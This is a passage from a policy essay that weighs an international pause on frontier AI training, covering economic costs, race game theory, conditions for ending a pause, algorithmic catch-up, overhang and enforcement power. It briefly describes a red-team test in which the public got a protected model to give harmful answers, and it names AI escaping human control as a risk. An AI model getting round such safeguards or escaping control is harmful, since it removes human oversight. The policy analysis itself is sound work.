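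For comparison, Kingston expected the larger oil fields in Antarctica to hold about 6 billion barrels. Even at $100 a barrel, that oil would sell for $600 billion before costs, less than the four companies plan to invest in a single year.

Much of the equipment that companies have bought for data centres would stay in use during a halt to training, however. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, companies could keep using their chips to run existing models. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand for its services still exceeded supply, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Companies would instead lose the better models they expect to sell later, and investors who had paid for that growth would probably oppose the pause.

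The cost of a pause could also fall without any agreement. Chittum reports that heavy spending on AI infrastructure helped push Amazon's free cash flow from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. If the returns disappoint, companies may cut back, as Britain and the Netherlands did when Antarctic whaling became unprofitable. A pause would then require smaller cuts and be easier to keep. Strong demand suggests that companies have not reached that point yet.

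Most of the precedents required governments to give up less than an AI pause would. The mining ban closed no mines, hardly any government wanted babies to be cloned, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty let weapons laboratories move their tests underground. The two clearer sacrifices were the 1958 halt in nuclear testing and the end of most minke whaling in the late 1980s. The testing halt soon collapsed, and the end of most minke whaling depended partly on American threats to Japan's fishing industry.

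A pause that required large sacrifices would still be possible, because governments accept such sacrifices when they believe the alternative is worse. Carlsmith repeats an example from the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who point out that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. But the Allies were fighting enemies who had already attacked, and the danger from superintelligence is still a forecast that many officials doubt.

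### When holding back pays

Many people describe the race to build AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks this may be too pessimistic, because a country that builds superintelligence can destroy itself as well as its rival. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

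Carlsmith does not say how much each surviving world is worth, so the values below are an addition to his example. Extinction is worth 0, survival under your own country's order is worth 1, and survival under the rival's order is worth v. A shared outcome is worth (1 + v)/2, halfway between the last two. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first.

| | The rival holds back | The rival rushes |
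|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × (1 + v)/2 = 0.45(1 + v) | 0.4v |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.2v |

If the rival rushes, rushing is better for you at any v up to 1. If the rival holds back, holding back is better when

0.45(1 + v) > 0.5, which means v > 0.11.

Below that value, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A government that sees life under its rival as almost as bad as extinction will rush whatever the rival does. Above it, the race is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. It is then stable for both countries to hold back, because neither gains by rushing first, but it is also stable for both to rush.

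In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs a threat of punishment large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, whereas in a stag hunt it mainly has to give each side confidence that the other is holding back. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but that pressure exists in both games, so it does not show which one they are in.

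Some doubt about the rival is tolerable in a stag hunt. If p is the chance that the rival rushes, holding back is still the better choice as long as

p < (0.45v − 0.05) ÷ (0.2 + 0.25v).

| Value of survival under the rival's order (v) | Highest chance of a rushing rival at which holding back still pays |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 24 percent |
| 0.5 | 54 percent |
| 0.75 | 74 percent |
| 1 | 89 percent |

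Inspections and chip records would lower p. A costly signal might too, which is partly why Lifland wants the United States to pause first and then negotiate with China. In a prisoner's dilemma, pausing first would only give the rival a head start.

The result depends heavily on how much risk a government sees in its own project. Suppose it puts this risk at q instead of 50 percent and still expects a 10 percent risk if nobody rushes. Holding back is then the better choice only if v is greater than 2(1 − q)/0.9 − 1. At a risk of 30 percent, v must exceed 0.56. At 10 percent, waiting makes nobody safer, and a government that prefers its own order will always rush. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, so a government that agreed with him would have little reason to stop. Carlsmith accepts that a country that does not believe in the danger may race regardless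 and may not even want a general slowdown.

The assumption that a shared outcome would fall halfway between the two orders is also generous. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a pause froze that lead, China might expect the outcome to be only a quarter Chinese, which it would value at 0.25 + 0.75v. China would then benefit from holding back only if v exceeded about 0.41. The Soviet Union was in a similar position when it joined a halt that preserved an American lead in 1958, and it was the first to resume testing. A pause that let China catch up would reduce this problem but give the United States a reason to leave.

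### How a pause would end

Most proposals for a pause describe what should stop in much more detail than how it should start again. Finke examined agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate. None sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave before then.

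That omission would matter more for AI. Training compute is only a proxy for danger, so a limit on it also blocks useful models. Finke therefore looks for "relaxation conditions" that would let governments raise the limit in steps. A good condition would track risk accurately, be easy to verify, leave governments enough freedom and have worked in earlier treaties. He considers accurate tracking of risk most important, but the most accurate conditions are often the hardest to verify.

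- A fixed date is easy to verify and common in treaties, but safety research may not have finished by then. Companies that expect the limit to lapse can also prepare for a burst of training.
- A panel of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough to continue. It might weigh the risks differently from the governments, which would then have to accept its verdict or overrule it.
- A technical test looks more objective but can give false comfort. In one test that Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten of the test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.
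- A long period without accidents would be weak evidence that more powerful models were safe. Anyone who wanted to prolong the pause could also cause an accident on purpose.

Finke recommends leaving the conditions for resuming training open at first. The limit would apply for five years while a new organisation worked them out. They would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments had not accepted the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention, under which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before deciding what to restrict. For AI, the restrictions would come first because development is much faster.

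The whaling moratorium's text called for a review, but the members of the International Whaling Commission never used the formula their scientists produced for setting safe catch limits. An AI pause could face the same problem, because an expert body can propose conditions for ending a pause but can't make governments accept them.

The outcome when governments disagree therefore matters as much as the conditions. The limit on whaling stays at zero unless three-quarters of the voting members change it, and the mining ban in Antarctica stays until binding rules on mining replace it. Finke's agreement would lapse, so a government that wanted to resume training would only have to reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. But governments that feared being trapped, as Japan was by the whaling vote, would find a pause with an end date easier to join.

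Finke suggests that states wanting to leave early give four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site is 12 months. If members gave notice as soon as work began, they would be free to train again by the time the data centre opened. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

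Four months' notice is shorter than the period required by nearly three-quarters of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires longer notice and limits a departing country's chips. These terms would better protect the members who stay, because the departing country would otherwise have its data centres ready, but they would also keep members bound if an outsider caught up quickly. A treaty might therefore need a short notice period for withdrawals prompted by an outside threat and a long one for all others.

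Carlsmith prefers a system that approves each new stage of development separately, with standards that change as people learn more. Within one country, a regulator could examine a company's secret methods and approve its next model. An international body would find this much harder, because American officials would assume that anything its Chinese staff saw would reach Chinese laboratories. The United States might therefore have to give away its lead to get permission to continue.

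Carlsmith also warns against demanding proof of perfect safety before a pause can end. During a pause, people keep dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure, and the world still faces nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He puts the average person's risk of such a death at about 0.75 percent a year (60 million deaths among 8 billion people), and the annual risk of a catastrophe unrelated to AI that ends or permanently cripples civilisation at 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight people gave to future generations. He thinks research could easily achieve this for several years but perhaps not for decades. Support for a pause may therefore weaken for good reasons as the easiest safety research gets done.

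### Research that shifts elsewhere

Substitution helped the Partial Test Ban Treaty last, but in AI it could defeat the purpose of an agreement. If a treaty limited only training compute, companies could move their researchers to work on better algorithms, better data and smaller models. Finke acknowledges that a compute limit alone "will not pause AI development". The same shift would happen on a smaller scale under Amodei's waiting period.

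Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14. If a country stops at the frontier and another project continues with a share s of its compute, the time until the second project catches up is

halving time × log₂(1/s).

| Share of the leader's compute | Halving every 5 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
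|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1 percent | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

At the middle rate, a project with 1 percent of the leader's compute would catch up before Finke's five years were over, but only to a model that already existed when the pause began. If the first truly dangerous model needed ten times as much compute as that existing model, the project would need another 2.2 years to build it.

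A pause would probably slow algorithmic improvement, because researchers test new algorithms by training models, and less compute means fewer experiments. AI that does research could speed progress up again, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could prevent anyone from building catastrophically dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, especially if it lowered the compute limit as algorithms improved. He doubts that it could do this for decades.

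Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips, which would make the pause more effective but harder to keep. Neither the United States nor China could be sure that the other had stopped its research. Carlsmith fears that each would then continue in secret because it expected the other to, and that they would keep competing on algorithms even if the agreement on chips held.

A pause would be easier to keep, without much added danger, if companies could still sell existing models and build specialised ones. Aguirre hopes that such tools could provide most of what people want from advanced AI. Carlsmith expects them to provide less than that, but he thinks governments are more likely to accept a pause that allows them. These tools could serve the same purpose as underground tests did for the Joint Chiefs in 1963, as long as they did not also help companies design more powerful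 general models.

### A sudden jump when the pause ends

Better algorithms and spare chips could accumulate during a pause, so that the first models trained afterwards would be far more capable than any before them. Opponents of a pause call this an overhang. They argue that frequent small improvements are safer, because developers can find each model's faults before building the next.

The jump could be large. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, the same chips would provide about 180 times as much effective compute after five years (2 to the power of 7.5). If the pause halved the rate of progress, they would provide about 13 times as much. Any data centres built in the meantime would add to this.

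Governments could avoid a sudden jump by raising the limit gradually, as Finke suggests, and by restricting chip production during the pause, as the draft treaty allows. The progress that makes up the overhang would also have happened without a pause, and probably sooner. The pause would give researchers extra years to study existing models and prepare for stronger ones.

These replies assume the pause ends as planned. If it collapsed because one country left, the others would probably remove their limits at once. The 1961 collapse of the nuclear testing halt led to a similar burst of tests. A pause likely to collapse therefore carries a larger risk of a jump than one that governments can relax step by step.

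### Power in the hands of the enforcers

An AI pause would need stronger institutions than any of the earlier agreements had. Inspectors in Antarctica can only look and report, whereas officials under the draft AI treaty could shut down data centres.

Carlsmith's most salient worry about restraint doing more harm than good is that it could concentrate power. He is less concerned about regulation within one country, because a regulator can have the power to stop a product without controlling it. The American aviation regulator, for example, approves aircraft but does not build them. No neutral authority can do this between countries. Governments might instead merge their AI work into a single project, or one country might use its military strength to impose the rules. In either case, the enforcer could end up controlling the most powerful AI. He also considers the surveillance needed to stop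 secret research on algorithms much more frightening than checks on chips.

Unrestrained development could also concentrate power in whichever company or government reached superintelligence first. A pause might give legislatures and courts time to prepare for that. Which danger is greater depends on the design of the pause. An agreement that limited only very large training runs would need far less surveillance than one that also policed research, though it would hold AI back less.

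Carlsmith lists safeguards such as dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing their work and making their powers expire unless governments renew them. Expiring powers would limit abuse but would also give every member a regular chance to end the pause.

### States that stay outside

The Partial Test Ban Treaty survived years of French and Chinese atmospheric tests because those tests did not threaten the superpowers' lead. An outsider that built superintelligence could overtake every member of an AI agreement. Members would therefore watch outsiders closely and might leave as soon as one seemed to be catching up. Finke's withdrawal clause is meant for this situation.

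Few countries could exploit a pause at first, because frontier training needs chips from a handful of suppliers. If the United States, China and the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines all joined, a newcomer would have trouble buying what it needed. The members could also reward countries for joining. The Madrid Protocol gives a say in Antarctic decisions only to states that have ratified it, and an AI agreement could share advanced models and medical discoveries with its members. Both methods would become less effective as better algorithms reduced the number of chips an outsider needed.

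A pause by the United States and its allies alone would be much easier to exploit. Carlsmith thinks advocates of a pause have been too reluctant to admit that it could help authoritarian countries catch up.

Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher at Deakin University in Australia, takes this objection further in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026). He argues that even a narrow pause would fail as soon as one side suspected the other of cheating. He points out that within a year of US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China, the Chinese company SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company noted that rival models could already reproduce the weakness that had caused concern.

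In both examples, one government restricted a company or a rival, so they are better evidence against a partial pause than against an agreement that China joined willingly. They do show how quickly others can fill a gap. Amir prefers rules that benefit each country whatever its rivals do, such as human approval for any use of lethal force and a direct line for crises involving AI. These would probably last longer than a pause, but neither would slow the development of more powerful models.
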